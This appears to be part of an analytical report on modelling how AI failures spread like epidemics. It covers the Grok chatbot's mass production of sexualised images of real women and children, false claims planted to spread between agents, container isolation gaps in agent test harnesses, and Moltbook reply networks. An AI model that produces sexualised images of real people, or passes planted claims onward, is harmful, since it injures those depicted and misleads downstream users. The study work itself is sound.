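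Adding up φ over all later times gives the branching ratio n, the average number of acts that one act directly triggers. It is a reproduction number for acts instead of people. At n = 0.8, as in the earlier example with R = 0.8, each background act leads to an average of five acts, including itself, so earlier acts trigger four out of every five. The share of acts that are triggered is therefore n. *Apparent criticality and calibration issues in the Hawkes self-excited point process model* (2013) specifies that this holds only if the background rate is constant and n is below 1.

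A constant background rate, μ, is a poor assumption when a famous person draws attention to a misuse. If thousands of people respond directly to that person's post, their acts cluster in time, and the model will count much of the cluster as imitation. *Expecting to be HIP* (2016), which models the popularity of online videos, includes outside stimuli as a separate input and argues that, for most online items, these stimuli and users' reactions interact continually. This approach requires a record of the stimuli. Even with that record, acts the model labels "triggered" may not be imitation, because people with similar interests could independently produce the same statistical pattern.

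### The Grok images

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began flooding its chatbot, Grok, with requests to sexualise photographs of real women and children. xAI, which makes Grok, also owns X. Grok posted the altered images publicly from its own account, where potential imitators could see them immediately.

In the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) used data from the analytics company Tweet Binder and found that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images from 31 December to 8 January, up from 311,762 in the previous nine days. On 31 December, Grok's owner, Elon Musk, had shared a Grok image of himself in a bikini.

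Several groups estimated how many of the images were sexualised. The Times had two AI models classify 525,000 images and checked a selection by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reports that the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, found 12,995 sexualised images in a random sample of 20,000. AI Forensics' *AI-generated Image Abuse* (2026) covers another 20,000 images, collected without filtering for content. The deepfake researcher Genevieve Oh analysed one day of Grok's output, and the resulting count appears in The Star's *Musk's Grok AI generated thousands of undressed images per hour on X* (2026).

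| Count by | Period of images examined | What it counted | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Forensics | 25 December to 1 January | People in minimal attire | 53% of the sample |
| Conger and colleagues | 1 to 7 January | Sexualised images of women | At least 41%, or 1.8 million of 4.4 million |
| Center for Countering Digital Hate | 29 December to 8 January | Sexualised images of women, men or children | 65%, or 3.0 million of about 4.6 million |
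| Genevieve Oh | 24 hours, 5 to 6 January | Sexually suggestive or nudifying images | About 6,700 an hour |

The estimates differ at least partly because the sources counted different things. The Center counted underwear and swimwear as sexual and included men and children, while the Times made a deliberately conservative estimate for women only. Oh's rate amounts to about 160,000 images a day, and the Times total to about 200,000 a day. The Center's estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because it scales up from 101 images. Sampling error alone would allow a range of roughly 19,000 to 28,000, and any classification mistakes would add to the uncertainty.

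The total number of images rose about 14-fold between the two nine-day periods. About half the images in the AI Forensics sample were already sexualised, and most of that sample predates the surge. Sexualised images therefore probably grew roughly in line with the total, though the definitions differ too much for an exact comparison. AI Forensics also reports that requests to undress people escalated throughout December, so Musk's post cannot have started the misuse.

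X restricted Grok's image feature to paying users on 8 January, according to Conger and colleagues, or 9 January, according to AI Forensics. Verified users made 22% of the images before the change and virtually all of them afterwards. If verified users had kept making images at the same rate, the restriction would have cut the total by about 78%. The Times reports a significant reduction but gives no figure.

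By 13 and 14 January, fewer than 10% of the images in AI Forensics' sample showed people in minimal attire. On 15 January, X announced measures to stop Grok's account from producing intimate images of real people. The timing suggests that restricting the feature worked, but by then French and British regulators had opened investigations and two countries had blocked Grok, so some users may have stopped for other reasons.

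Despite the restrictions, Grok's separate app and website still generated sexual images, and images it had generated earlier remained on X. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reports that 29% of the sexualised images of children in the Center's sample were still accessible on 15 January.

In June 2026, IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* summarised a later assessment by the magazine WIRED. Researchers told WIRED that filters added since January appeared to have reduced "undress" images of real people. Sexualised deepfakes of famous women were still available.

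### Who influenced whom?

The Grok totals do not show how much of the increase came from imitation and how much from a shared response to Musk's post. If the 311,762 images in the earlier period represent an unchanged background rate, earlier acts triggered about 93% of the later 4.4 million. If Musk's post and the news coverage raised the background rate tenfold, earlier acts triggered only about 29%.

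The totals also count images, whereas Bass's equation counts people. A 14-fold rise could come from 14 times as many users or from the same users making 14 times as many images. *Grok'd*, the Centre for Information Resilience's analysis of about 1,600 abusive requests made in one hour on 7 January, found that prolific accounts made a substantial part of them. Removing those accounts could therefore reduce the number of images much more than the number of people involved.

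More than half of the requests in that sample used similar or repeated wording. Users may have copied one another, but prolific users may also have repeated their own wording, and short requests for the same thing tend to look alike. CIR also selected the requests partly by keyword, which would make them look more uniform.

The clearest sign that users influenced one another directly comes from a sample of about 500 posts collected by a doctoral researcher at Trinity College Dublin. The Guardian reported that users in the sample coached one another on their requests. This shows that some influence took place, but not how many people would have misused the system without it.

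AI Forensics found that 95% of posts mentioning Grok on X were replies to other people's posts. These replies don't provide a ready-made contact network for tracing how misuse spreads, because a reply beneath a woman's photograph shows whom the request targeted but not which earlier misuse, if any, the requester was imitating.

No known study traces misuse from one Grok user to another. The closest work is *From Celebrities to Anyone* (2026), which examined 80,366 posts on 4chan over 41 days. Because users there publicly ask others to make sexual images, the researchers could observe both the person who made a request and the person who fulfilled it. The study documents cooperation between two people, but not whether seeing the result led a third person to make a first request.

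Growth in visible examples can also come from advertising. *It Takes a Forum* (2026) found promoters on Reddit using generated images as adverts, with referral links to commercial services. One post from July 2025 drew hundreds of replies containing referrals, and the pattern suggested that bots did some of the promotion. Researchers who fit a model only to the number of posts could mistake this advertising for users imitating each other.

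In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses*, Tucker-Ray, Swanberg and colleagues (2026) studied ordinary use in a sample of 2.1 million conversations involving Google's image models. They matched groups of conversations to social media trends. Their method protects privacy by releasing only aggregate results, so it can show that a trend reached the models but not who passed it to whom.

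To trace influence, researchers would need to know when each account first misused the system and what it had seen before then. Outsiders seldom have such records. Marsh, in *Sexualized images on X*, writes that X blocked research by his organisation, AlgorithmWatch, into sexualised AI images on the platform.

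## How are these models built from interaction data?

A deployment's records list events such as messages, file reads and purchases. Even with full access to these records, a modeller has to decide how to turn the events into nodes, contacts and cases before simulating a network. Each decision can change the estimate of R.

### What the records show

Each layer has its own kind of record, with its own gaps.

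| Layer | Useful records | Common gaps |
|---|---|---|
| People | Account logs, posts, replies and shares | What people saw elsewhere; anyone without an account |
| Agent sessions | Message traces, including the text each session received | What another company's agents received |
| Shared tools and memory | Logs of reads and writes | Reads, if the system logs only writes |
| Organisations | Contracts and records of data exchanged | Confidential terms and volumes |
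| Models and suppliers | Supplier registers and version histories | Which customers received which version, and when |

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to keep a register of their contracts with technology suppliers and make it available to their supervisors. A supervisor could use these registers to replace the synthetic service links in a model like Leytes's with real ones. Outside researchers generally can't see the registers, and a contract doesn't show how many of a bank's decisions depend on the service.

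When one company contacts another, the sender's log records what was sent and the recipient's log records what arrived and what happened next, so neither company has the full record. If each company keeps a random tenth of its sessions to limit how much private data it stores, only about one contact in a hundred will be recorded at both ends. The companies could match identical messages without revealing them by exchanging hashes (short codes computed from a text). But if an agent rewords a false claim, its hash changes and the companies would miss the match.

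Provider logs also cover only the people who use a system directly. In *The Epidemiology of Artificial Intelligence*, Parikh, McCormick and colleagues (2026) borrow the distinction between personal and ambient exposure from air pollution research. Personal exposure is a person's deliberate use of an AI tool. Ambient exposure comes from AI in the surrounding institutions and media, such as when an insurer uses it to judge a claim or a platform uses it to rank a news feed, and can affect people who never use an AI tool themselves.

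In a layered network, personal exposure is a contact from an agent session to a user, which the provider can log. Ambient exposure often reaches people through organisations, so a modeller needs the insurer's records or a survey of the public to find it. In a survey of 1,163 US adults that Parikh and colleagues use, 57% used generative AI for at least one personal purpose. A model built from chatbot logs would leave out many of the other 43%, including any whose claims a faulty system had rejected. It would also underrepresent less educated adults, since 73% of those without a high school diploma rarely or never used AI, compared with 41% of those with a degree.

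### Nodes, contacts and direction

For failures that spread through an agent's working context, the session is usually a better node than the agent. Suppose a company runs the same agent a hundred times a day, and each run starts with an empty context. If the modeller treats the agent as one node, a false claim from the first session will seem to carry over to every later session, although none of them received it.

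The modeller then needs a rule for what counts as a contact. "A sent a message to B" is easy to check, but software may shorten or drop the message before B's model reads it. "B's context included text from A" is a better test of whether A could have influenced B. The two rules can give different networks. MetaGPT, a framework that organises agents like a software company, passes work through a series of stages. *From Spark to Fire* notes that later agents read several earlier documents as well as the latest one, so a diagram of the stages would leave out some contacts.

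Arrows should run from the source of the content to whoever received it, which is often the opposite of how a log stores the event. When an agent opens a file, the agent starts the exchange, but the content moves from the file to the agent. When B replies to A on a forum, or on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, many datasets store an arrow from B to A. The reply is evidence that B read A's post, so the arrow should run from A to B.

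If a modeller reverses every arrow by mistake, the spectral radius of the adjacency matrix stays the same, so they might not notice the error. But a node that thousands of others read would become one that reads thousands of others, and a safeguard meant for the most dangerous source would go to the wrong node.

Contacts can also be weighted, for example by the number of messages between two sessions. The adoption probability has to use the same unit as the contact count. Suppose 12 messages containing a false claim reach six agents, and four of them adopt it. That is 1/3 of an adoption per message, or 2/3 per recipient. If each infectious agent sends two messages to each of three recipients, R is 2, whether calculated by message (6 × 1/3) or by recipient (3 × 2/3). Multiplying the three recipients by the per-message figure would give 1, half the correct value.

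### Contacts in time order

Suppose four agents exchange three messages. A writes to B at 09:00, C writes to D at 09:05, and B writes to C at 09:10. A static graph, which ignores the times, contains the path A → B → C → D. But C wrote to D before hearing from B, so nothing from A could have reached D.

Content can travel along a path only if the contacts happen in order. If three contacts each happen once, in random order, only one of the six possible orders lets content travel the whole way. With five contacts, it is one in 120. A static graph ignores this order, so it exaggerates reach most for long chains, which also make an outbreak look large.

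If the same three messages go out every day, A's content can reach D at 09:05 the next morning, provided that C still has it. An agent that starts each day with an empty context won't have kept the content, but one that saves notes to permanent memory may have. The modeller therefore has to know both when contacts occurred and how long each node retains content.

The times also have to be precise. Grouping contacts by the hour would put all three messages together and lose their order. Different companies' clocks may also disagree. If the clock that stamped B's message ran six minutes fast, B really wrote to C at 09:04, and A's content could have reached D.

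### Paths that could carry content

Without records of actual contacts, a modeller may have to work from a system's design, which shows only where content could go. Software for testing AI agents often runs many tasks in parallel, each in a supposedly separate environment. Wu and colleagues audited such software and separated possible paths from actual contacts. They examined 14 deployment cases across 15 public code repositories, for agents that write code, browse the web, operate phones and do other tasks, and ran five small tests of particular communication paths and barriers.

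| Software | How it separates runs | What the audit found |
|---|---|---|
| mini-SWE-agent | Separate containers on one default network | One container could read new text from another |
| Harbor | A separate network for each project | A direct read from another project failed |
| SWE-bench Pro (scoring) | Different file names in a shared workspace | One attempt could overwrite another's work |
| WebArena, through BrowserGym | Separate browser sessions, but shared applications and accounts | A possible path, identified from the code |
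| τ-bench (retail tasks) | New data for each run | Two runs had independent data |

In the mini-SWE-agent test, the researchers started a small service in one container (an isolated environment for running software) and read from it in another. Three newly generated pieces of text arrived unchanged. An attempt to read the text before it was available failed, so the second container did not already have a copy. When the researchers turned off the second container's network, it could no longer read from the service.

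The researchers gave the second container the first one's address, and no AI model took part. The test therefore showed that a path existed, but not that an agent would find or use it.

Counting possible paths as contacts can greatly overstate R. If 100 runs share a network, each has a possible path to the 99 others. Treating every path as a contact, with an adoption probability of 0.4, would give R = 99 × 0.4 = 39.6. If no agent ever contacts another, R through this network is zero. An audit alone can't show where a deployment falls between these extremes. It can still identify which paths an operator should close, and closing a path prevents spread along it whether or not agents would have found it.

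### Estimating adoption and recovery

Suppose the records show that 12 agents were each exposed once to a false claim and four of them then became cases. The estimated adoption probability is 4/12, or 0.33. The 95% Wilson interval, a standard range for a proportion from a small sample, runs from about 0.14 to 0.61. If each case has three contacts, the best estimate of R is 1.0, but R could lie between about 0.4 and 1.8, so the data can't show whether the deployment is above or below the threshold.

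If the true adoption probability were 0.4, making R 1.2, the modeller would need roughly 200 exposures to place R above 1 with the same confidence. With 80 cases in 200 exposures, the interval for R is about 1.00 to 1.41. This calculation also assumes that the exposures are independent and the number of contacts is exactly three. Data from 200 exposures to one false claim, all involving the same model, may be of little use in estimating R for the next claim.

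Mistakes in labelling cases can matter as much as the size of the sample. Suppose 5% of exposed agents really adopt an error, and each case has 12 contacts, so R is 0.6. An automated detector catches 80% of the cases but also flags 5% of the agents that did not adopt the error. It will report cases in

0.80 × 0.05 + 0.05 × 0.95 = 8.75%

of exposed agents, for an apparent R of 1.05. If the modeller has measured the detector's error rates on a sample that people checked by hand, the correction is simple:

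true share = (reported share − false-alarm rate) / (detection rate − false-alarm rate)

Here that is (0.0875 − 0.05)/(0.80 − 0.05), which gives back 5%. Whoever checks the sample shouldn't know which agents had contact with a case, because they may otherwise look harder at those agents and find more errors there even if nothing has spread.

The modeller estimates the recovery rate by dividing the number of recoveries by the total time agents spent infectious. Suppose four sessions each drop a false claim after five minutes, and a fifth holds it for 20 minutes until its task ends. There were four recoveries in 40 minutes, a rate of 0.1 per minute, so agents stay infectious for ten minutes on average. Leaving out the fifth session because it never recovered would give an average of five minutes and halve the estimate of R.

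### Fitting a spread equation to agent traces

When an agent reads several others at once, the records often can't show which of them caused it to adopt a claim. *From Spark to Fire* handles this with an equation for the probability s_i(t) that agent i holds the claim in round t:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ)s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π(1 − βs_j(t))]

The first part covers agents that already hold the claim and keep it, where δ is the chance of dropping it in a round. The second part covers agents that newly adopt it. Each upstream agent j that holds the claim has a chance β of passing it on, and the product Π runs over all the agents whose output i reads. If β is 0.3 and two upstream agents hold the claim, the chance that at least one passes it on is 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

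To estimate β and δ, the researchers ran groups of five agents for five rounds, repeating this 20 times in each of four layouts. They planted a random codeword and counted an agent as a case if its output contained that exact codeword. They then searched values of β and δ between 0 and 1 for the pair whose curve came closest to the average share of cases in each round.

| Layout | β | δ | Final share of agents with the codeword |
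|---|---|---|---|
| One hub, four workers | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Chain with some return links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Every agent reads every other | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The curves fit well, with typical errors of about three to seven percentage points. But each fit adjusts two numbers to match four points, so a close match is weak evidence for the equation. The codeword also has no meaning, so β measures how often agents repeat a piece of text, whereas the paper's definition of adoption requires an agent to rely on the claim or commit to it.

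Some estimates are at the limit of the permitted range, including δ in the hub layout, which is at the minimum of zero. The experiment made values near zero likely, because agents have little reason to correct a meaningless codeword. Once every agent in a run had produced the codeword, the researchers also filled in any remaining rounds as fully infected, so the data could not show later recoveries.

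The researchers also tried a second version of the equation, which treats β as a rate, so that one upstream agent has a 1 − e^(−β) chance of passing on the claim. In three of the four layouts, the best β was 1, the highest value in the search. They suggest that this version spreads the claim too readily when work passes through stages. A simpler explanation is that the search didn't include high enough values. At β = 1, the chance is only 63%, while the first version needed 67%, 92% and 85% in those three layouts. A rate can exceed 1, and matching 92% would take a rate of about 2.5.

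Near-zero values of δ cause trouble for the threshold, because the paper's measure of risk is

R ≈ β × spectral radius of the adjacency matrix / δ

When all five agents read one another, the spectral radius is 4 and R is 0.37 × 4/0.025, or about 59. If δ were 0.01 instead of 0.025, a difference that 20 short runs could easily miss, R would be 148. In the hub layout, δ is zero, so the formula divides by zero. The researchers recognise this and instead check whether β times the spectral radius exceeds δ. But with δ at zero, any network with a loop passes that check, however small β is.

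To test a safeguard, the researchers took a group of agents built with LangGraph, a framework that uses a central supervisor, and added a filter that checks claims before passing them on. With the strictest setting, β fell from 0.42 to 0.04 and the final share of cases fell from 80% to 4%. The spread had almost stopped, but the network was still above the threshold by the paper's criterion because the fitted δ was zero.

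For the one-way chain, by contrast, R understates the spread. R is zero, as it was for the supplier with a faulty update, because the chain has no loops, but the codeword still reached 92% of the agents.

The fits also give every agent the same starting probability, so they don't account for where the spread began. In separate tests, an error planted at the supervisor of a LangGraph group reached every agent, while one planted at a worker reached 9.7% of them. For CrewAI, another framework with a central manager, the figures were 100% and 15.9%.

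The equation fits less well when the planted content has meaning. When the researchers applied it to logs from six frameworks in which they had planted false claims, the typical error rose to about 17 percentage points. For CrewAI, the error was 22 points on a curve that ended at 42%. The fitted values are therefore more useful for comparing versions of the same system, such as with and without a filter, than for predicting spread in a different deployment.

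### A matrix of influence between models

Influence can also be a matter of degree, as when one model gradually changes how another works. *Contagion Networks* (Liu, 2026) estimates a matrix of such influence among three agents. Each agent has weights for five ways of answering a question, such as working step by step or citing evidence. In each round, one agent answers in two of these ways and another judges which answer is better. A program then raises the winning way's weight by 8% and lowers the other's by 4%. The judge's influence is the size of the overall change in the weights after 20 rounds, relative to their starting values.

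Among three copies of a DeepSeek model with different instructions, the average influence of one agent on another ranged from 0.14 to 0.30. In a representative run with GPT-4o, DeepSeek and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, it ranged from about 0.12 to 0.19. The influence matrices had spectral radii of 1.39 for the DeepSeek copies and 1.30 for the mixed group. Because both exceed 1, Liu concludes that preferences would build up in a network where every agent judges every other.

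This conclusion depends on the 1s that Liu puts on the diagonal of the matrix to represent each agent's influence on itself. With these 1s and any positive influence in both directions, the spectral radius is always above 1. Two agents that influence each other by only 0.01 would have a spectral radius of 1.01. Liu acknowledges that this makes the criterion "nearly tautological". Without the 1s, the values are 0.39 and 0.30. Liu maintains that the conclusion still holds, but both values are below the usual threshold.

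Each entry measures how far an agent's weights moved in any direction and can't be negative, so random movement counts as influence. Because the entries aren't expected numbers of new cases, it's unclear why 1 should be a threshold.

Liu tested for this by replacing the judges with coin flips, but the paper gives two different sets of results. In one, average influence was 0.202 for real judges and 0.134 for coin flips (p = 0.18). In the other, it was 0.149 for real judges and 0.169 for coin flips (p = 0.59). Neither comparison reliably distinguishes real judges from chance. The matrix from the coin flips had a spectral radius of about 1.19, so by Liu's criterion, coin flips would also cause preferences to build up.

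Most of the main results come from four seeds, or repetitions with different random choices. For the DeepSeek agents, the 95% interval for the spectral radius is 1.37 to 1.41. Adjusting properly for so few seeds would widen it only slightly, to about 1.36 to 1.43. Four seeds are therefore enough to show that the procedure gives a similar number each time, but not that this number measures influence, because a procedure that mostly measured random drift could be just as consistent.

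Liu also tested the prediction directly in a single run where every agent judged the others. The evenness of each agent's weights, which Liu measures as entropy, fell by 0.9% to 1.6%. But entropy began at its maximum, so any change in the weights would have lowered it, whatever the cause. A better test would check whether each agent moved towards its judge's preferred method, and compare that movement with what coin flips would produce from the same starting point.

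### Influence, similarity and common inputs

Even with complete and precise records, agents in contact with a case may become cases for reasons other than influence. Shalizi and Thomas (2010), in *Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies*, imagine two friends who both jump off a bridge. One may have inspired the other, they may have become friends because they both enjoy taking risks, or the bridge may be collapsing, so that jumping is safer than staying. Restraining one friend would help keep the other from jumping only if the restrained friend influences the other.

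Homophily, the tendency of similar people to form ties, can be mistaken for influence when the trait they share affects their behaviour and nobody has recorded it. One friend's past behaviour is a clue to that friend's trait, which the other friend is likely to share. The first friend's behaviour therefore predicts the second's, even if neither influences the other. Shalizi and Thomas prove that, without strong assumptions, no amount of data on ties and behaviour is enough to distinguish this pattern from influence.

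The same thing can happen among agents. Suppose half the agents in a deployment work on hard tasks and fail 50% of the time, while the others work on easy tasks and fail 10% of the time. A scheduling program puts agents with similar tasks in contact, and no agent influences another. An agent whose neighbour has failed will then fail 43% of the time, compared with 24% for an agent whose neighbour has not. A modeller who took 43% as the adoption probability, with three contacts per case, would calculate an R of 1.3, although the true R is zero.

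Checking the direction of links doesn't reliably separate influence from other causes of similarity. In a study of obesity, Christakis and Fowler looked at friendships that only one person had declared. If Ian names Joey as a friend but Joey doesn't name Ian, they reasoned, influence should run mainly from Joey to Ian, while a shared cause should affect both equally. Shalizi and Thomas ran 5,000 simulations of 400 people who had a hidden trait but didn't influence one another. The estimated effect was still larger in the expected direction in about 77% of the simulations, because people named as friends tended to differ from those who named them.

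Recording the relevant traits would help, and this is easier for agents than for people because an operator can log each session's model version, instructions, task and source documents. Comparing sessions that match on all of these rules out many alternative explanations, including a corrupted file that both agents read. But some causes may remain hidden, such as how hard a particular task is for a particular model. Shalizi and Thomas also propose calculating how much of a pattern could arise from similarity alone, and using clusters in the network as a rough substitute for unrecorded traits.

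### Randomised and staggered exposure

An experiment avoids the problem by assigning exposure at random. With agents, a researcher can copy a session just before a message arrives and continue one copy with the message and the other without it. The copies have the same model, task and documents, so a consistent difference between them must come from the message. Because a model's output varies between runs, each pair needs many repetitions, which the handoff test by Wu and colleagues lacked.

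In a live deployment, an operator could randomly delay or withhold some messages that a task doesn't strictly need. In the example of hard and easy tasks, agents that received a failed neighbour's message would fail at the same rate as agents whose message was withheld, showing that the message had no effect.

Comparing agents that received the message with agents that didn't becomes unreliable if the first group passes the claim on to the second. Parikh and colleagues raise the same problem for people, since one person's use of an AI system can alter what others see in their feeds. One solution is to randomise whole teams or companies that have little contact with each other. The sample size is then effectively the number of teams or companies, so the experiment has to be much larger.

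Staggered exposure is useful when everyone will eventually receive a new feature. Suppose a company has 20 teams of agents and gives a shared memory to ten of them, chosen at random, a week before the others. That week, the failure rate rises from 5% to 12% in the teams with the memory and from 5% to 9% in the rest. Something common to all the teams, such as a model update, probably caused the four-point rise in the teams without the memory. The extra three-point rise in the teams with it is an estimate of the memory's effect. To check that errors in the memory caused this extra rise, and not the added text itself, the company could give some teams a memory filled with harmless notes.

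Deliberately showing people harmful examples to test whether they imitate misuse would be unethical, but a platform could hide such posts from randomly chosen groups of accounts first and from everyone else soon afterwards. If people do imitate the misuse they see, those in the first groups should be less likely to begin it during the delay than those who can still see the posts. Parikh and colleagues suggest using changes in platform rules or the law as natural experiments. These are harder to interpret when several things change at once, as when X restricted Grok's image feature while regulators were opening investigations.

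Wu and colleagues propose measuring a complete outbreak among agents by recording which session read which piece of content and what it then wrote or did, while varying the layout, the starting point and the safeguards. This experiment would measure contacts, adoption and recovery in the same system.

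## Where does a deployment differ from human contact patterns?

Epidemiologists built these models for people, who meet face to face, see a limited number of others each day and recover one at a time. An AI agent can read thousands of messages without replying to any, and a supplier can repair every copy of it at once. Some of these differences raise R and others lower it, so a model based on human contact patterns could overestimate or underestimate R.

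### How people meet

*Sample size in social contact surveys for epidemic modelling and risk prediction* calls POLYMOD the most widely used contact survey in epidemic modelling and uses its data to calculate reproduction numbers.

*Social Contacts and Mixing Patterns Relevant to the Spread of Infectious Diseases* (Mossong, Hens and colleagues, 2008) reports on POLYMOD, a survey in which 7,290 people in eight European countries kept a diary of everyone they had contact with during one day in 2005 or 2006. A contact was either touching someone, as in a handshake, or having a two-way conversation of at least three words in person. Both kinds of contact are mutual, so if Anna has a contact with Ben, Ben has one with Anna.

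Participants recorded 97,904 contacts, an average of 13.4 each. National averages ran from 8.0 in Germany to 19.8 in Italy, although researchers in Germany and three other countries told participants with many work contacts not to list them all. Children aged 10 to 14 averaged 18.2 contacts, while people aged 70 or over averaged 6.9. About 23% of contacts took place at home, 21% at work, 16% during leisure, 14% at school and 3% while travelling. Three quarters of contacts at home involved touch, compared with half of those at school.

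People, especially those aged 5 to 24, mostly met others of about their own age. Children also met adults about 30 to 35 years older, mainly at home. Mossong and colleagues turned these patterns into a next-generation matrix with 15 age bands, in which each entry is proportional to the contacts a person in one band has with people in another. They started a simulated epidemic with one infected 65-year-old. After five generations, the age mix of new cases no longer depended on who was infected first, and schoolchildren had the highest incidence.

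Two-way contact also sets a minimum for R, because the spectral radius of a two-way network is never smaller than the average number of contacts per node, as in the earlier example of 32 voting agents. One-way contacts have no such minimum, so applying an average from human contacts to agents that mostly read without replying could greatly overstate R.

### One organisation, several networks

*Technological networks and the spread of computer viruses* (Balthrop, Forrest and colleagues, 2004) compares four networks through which malicious software could spread. It also considers how many of the best-connected nodes a defender would have to protect to prevent an epidemic.

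| Network | Source of data | Connections per node | Best-connected nodes to protect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machines that can reach each other over the internet | The design of the internet | Nearly the same for every machine | Targeting them would not work |
| Machines with a shared administrator | 382 machines at a large corporation | Four distinct groups | Targeting them would not work |
| Email address books | A large university | Uneven, with some hubs | About 10% |
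| Email traffic | A large corporate department over four months | Uneven, with some hubs | About 87% |

Much of the research at the time assumed scale-free networks, in which most nodes have few connections and a few hubs have a great many. *Epidemics and immunization in scale-free networks* argues that the standard picture of epidemics does not fit computer viruses because they spread in such networks. Protecting the hubs works very well in scale-free networks. But neither email network was truly scale-free, and in the email traffic network a defender would have to protect nearly everyone.

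The two email networks differ because one represents viruses that find new targets by reading the address book, and the other represents viruses that look for addresses elsewhere on the machine. Balthrop and colleagues warn that virus writers could switch between methods to get around a defence. The contact network therefore depends on what is spreading as well as who is connected.

The same is true of an AI deployment, where a false claim spreads through messages and shared files, and a faulty update spreads through the links from supplier to customer. The operator can also change some of these links, for example by deciding which sessions may write to shared memory. The two corporate networks above show that one company can contain very different structures, but they describe machines and staff, not AI agents.

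### Replies between AI agents

Moltbook, the social network for AI agents, provides a more direct comparison. It launched in late January 2026 and works much like Reddit. Agents post and comment through software, while people mostly watch. Several research groups have built networks from its public records.

*The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) covers Moltbook's first 3.5 days and links two agents whenever one replied to the other's post or comment. *Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) covers 40 days and shows how the early picture changed, although it includes only some of the replies to comments.

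| Measure | Holtz, first 3.5 days | Zerhoudi and colleagues, first 40 days |
|---|---|---|
| Links that ran in both directions | 19.7% | 3.3% |
| Posts with at least one comment | 94.6% | 40.4% |
| Median time to the first comment | 24 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Lack of further replies | 93.5% of comments had none | 85.6% of threads had only direct comments on the post |

Reciprocity, in the first row, depends heavily on how a link is defined. *Let There Be Claws* (Price, AlMuhanna and colleagues, 2026) found reciprocity of only about 1% over 12 days. The researchers could collect only direct comments on posts, and at most 100 per post. If A writes a post, B comments and A answers B, Holtz's network has a link in each direction, but theirs has only the link from B to A. The studies also cover different dates, so the definition may not explain the whole gap.

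Holtz's reciprocity figure can make the agents' exchanges seem more mutual than they are. The network has 70,145 directed links between 63,246 pairs of agents, so 6,899 pairs replied in both directions. They account for 19.7% of links but only 10.9% of pairs. Holtz cites reciprocity of 30% to 70% in some human online networks. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite 22% for Twitter, but that figure measures mutual follows rather than replies. In POLYMOD, reciprocity would be 100% by definition, because contact is mutual.

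Holtz also found an assortativity of −0.210. Assortativity is the correlation between the numbers of connections at the two ends of a link, so a negative value means that agents with many connections tend to link to agents with few. The average agent replied to 11.7 others, but the median was one, because a small group did most of the replying. In Price and colleagues' data, one account commented on posts by 3,473 different authors in 12 days. That is about 290 a day, more than 20 times the number of people an average POLYMOD participant met in a day.

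In a model of spread, this account is a highly exposed reader, because content moves from the original poster to the account that replies, opposite to the direction of the reply link. It may not be especially influential, because nobody knows how many agents read its comments.

The same reversal changes the meaning of the most recent results. *Weaker Coherence, Weaker Reciprocity* (Di Ciocco, Díaz Celauro and colleagues, 2026) compares patterns among groups of three users on Moltbook, up to 31 July 2026, with those in six months of Reddit in 2008, soon after Reddit began letting users create communities. On Moltbook, the more common pattern was one user commenting on two others who neither replied nor interacted with each other. The paper calls this "broadcast-like", but in terms of exposure it is one reader with two sources. Two patterns were more common on Reddit: chains, through which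 a claim can travel onward, and groups in which two users commented on the same author, whose claim can therefore reach several readers. Moltbook's reply network therefore looks less favourable to transmission than early Reddit's.

The 24-second median measures the fastest of all the agents that might comment on a post, not the typical agent. Moltbook at the time instructed agents to check in every few hours. If the average post's 7.7 direct comments had arrived evenly over four hours, the first would typically have come after about 21 minutes. A minority of accounts must therefore have been responding almost immediately, and a model that gave every agent their speed would greatly overestimate how fast an outbreak spreads.

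Exact duplicates made up 34.1% of messages in Holtz's data, and seven templates accounted for 16.1%. Some agents may have copied others, but one operator running the same script on many accounts would produce the same duplicates. Because near-duplicates were rare among the remaining messages, matching hashes would find most of the repeated text, but it would not show whether the repetition came from transmission or common exposure.

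### Two measures of clustering

Clustering is the tendency of a node's contacts to be in contact with each other. Holtz reports two values of clustering for the same network, 0.470 and 0.043, because there are two ways to calculate it.

Mean local clustering is the share of a node's pairs of contacts that are linked to each other, averaged over all nodes. Global clustering is the share of linked pairs after pooling the pairs from all nodes. A hub with 100 contacts has 4,950 pairs, while a node with two contacts has one, so hubs dominate the global measure.

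Suppose a hub has 100 contacts, which form 50 linked couples. Each contact is linked only to the hub and to its own partner, and those two are linked to each other, so the contact's local clustering is 1. Only 50 of the 4,950 possible pairs of the hub's contacts are linked, so the hub's local clustering is about 0.01. Mean local clustering is 0.99, but global clustering is 0.03.

The global measure is usually more relevant to spread. It is the probability that, when a path runs from A through B to C, A and C are also linked directly. In Holtz's network it is 0.043, so most two-step paths lead to agents that the first agent is not directly linked to. The higher value mainly describes small accounts clustered around hubs.

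In *Structural Divergence Between AI-Agent and Human Social Networks in Moltbook*, Hou and Ji (2026) built a larger network of 17,417 agents from replies and found more clustering than in nearly all the human networks they compared it with. They call their measure the average clustering coefficient but define it with the formula for the global coefficient, so it is unclear which of the two the human figures match.

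Hou and Ji also report fewer connected groups of three than in randomly rewired networks where each agent keeps the same number of links. This is hard to reconcile with high clustering, because rewiring leaves the number of pairs of contacts roughly unchanged, so higher clustering should mean more triangles. They counted the groups of three in a sample of 5,000 agents, which may have contributed to the discrepancy. The POLYMOD data can't show whether agents cluster more than people do, because the diaries did not record whether a participant's contacts also met each other.

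### What the Moltbook records leave out

Holtz's data cover an unusual period, with about half of the 115,031 comments posted on 30 January, when the platform suddenly became popular. Longer datasets now make it easier to separate launch effects from lasting ones. They include *The Moltbook Observatory Archive* (2026), which is still growing and covered 78 days by mid-April. The network's one-way character has persisted.

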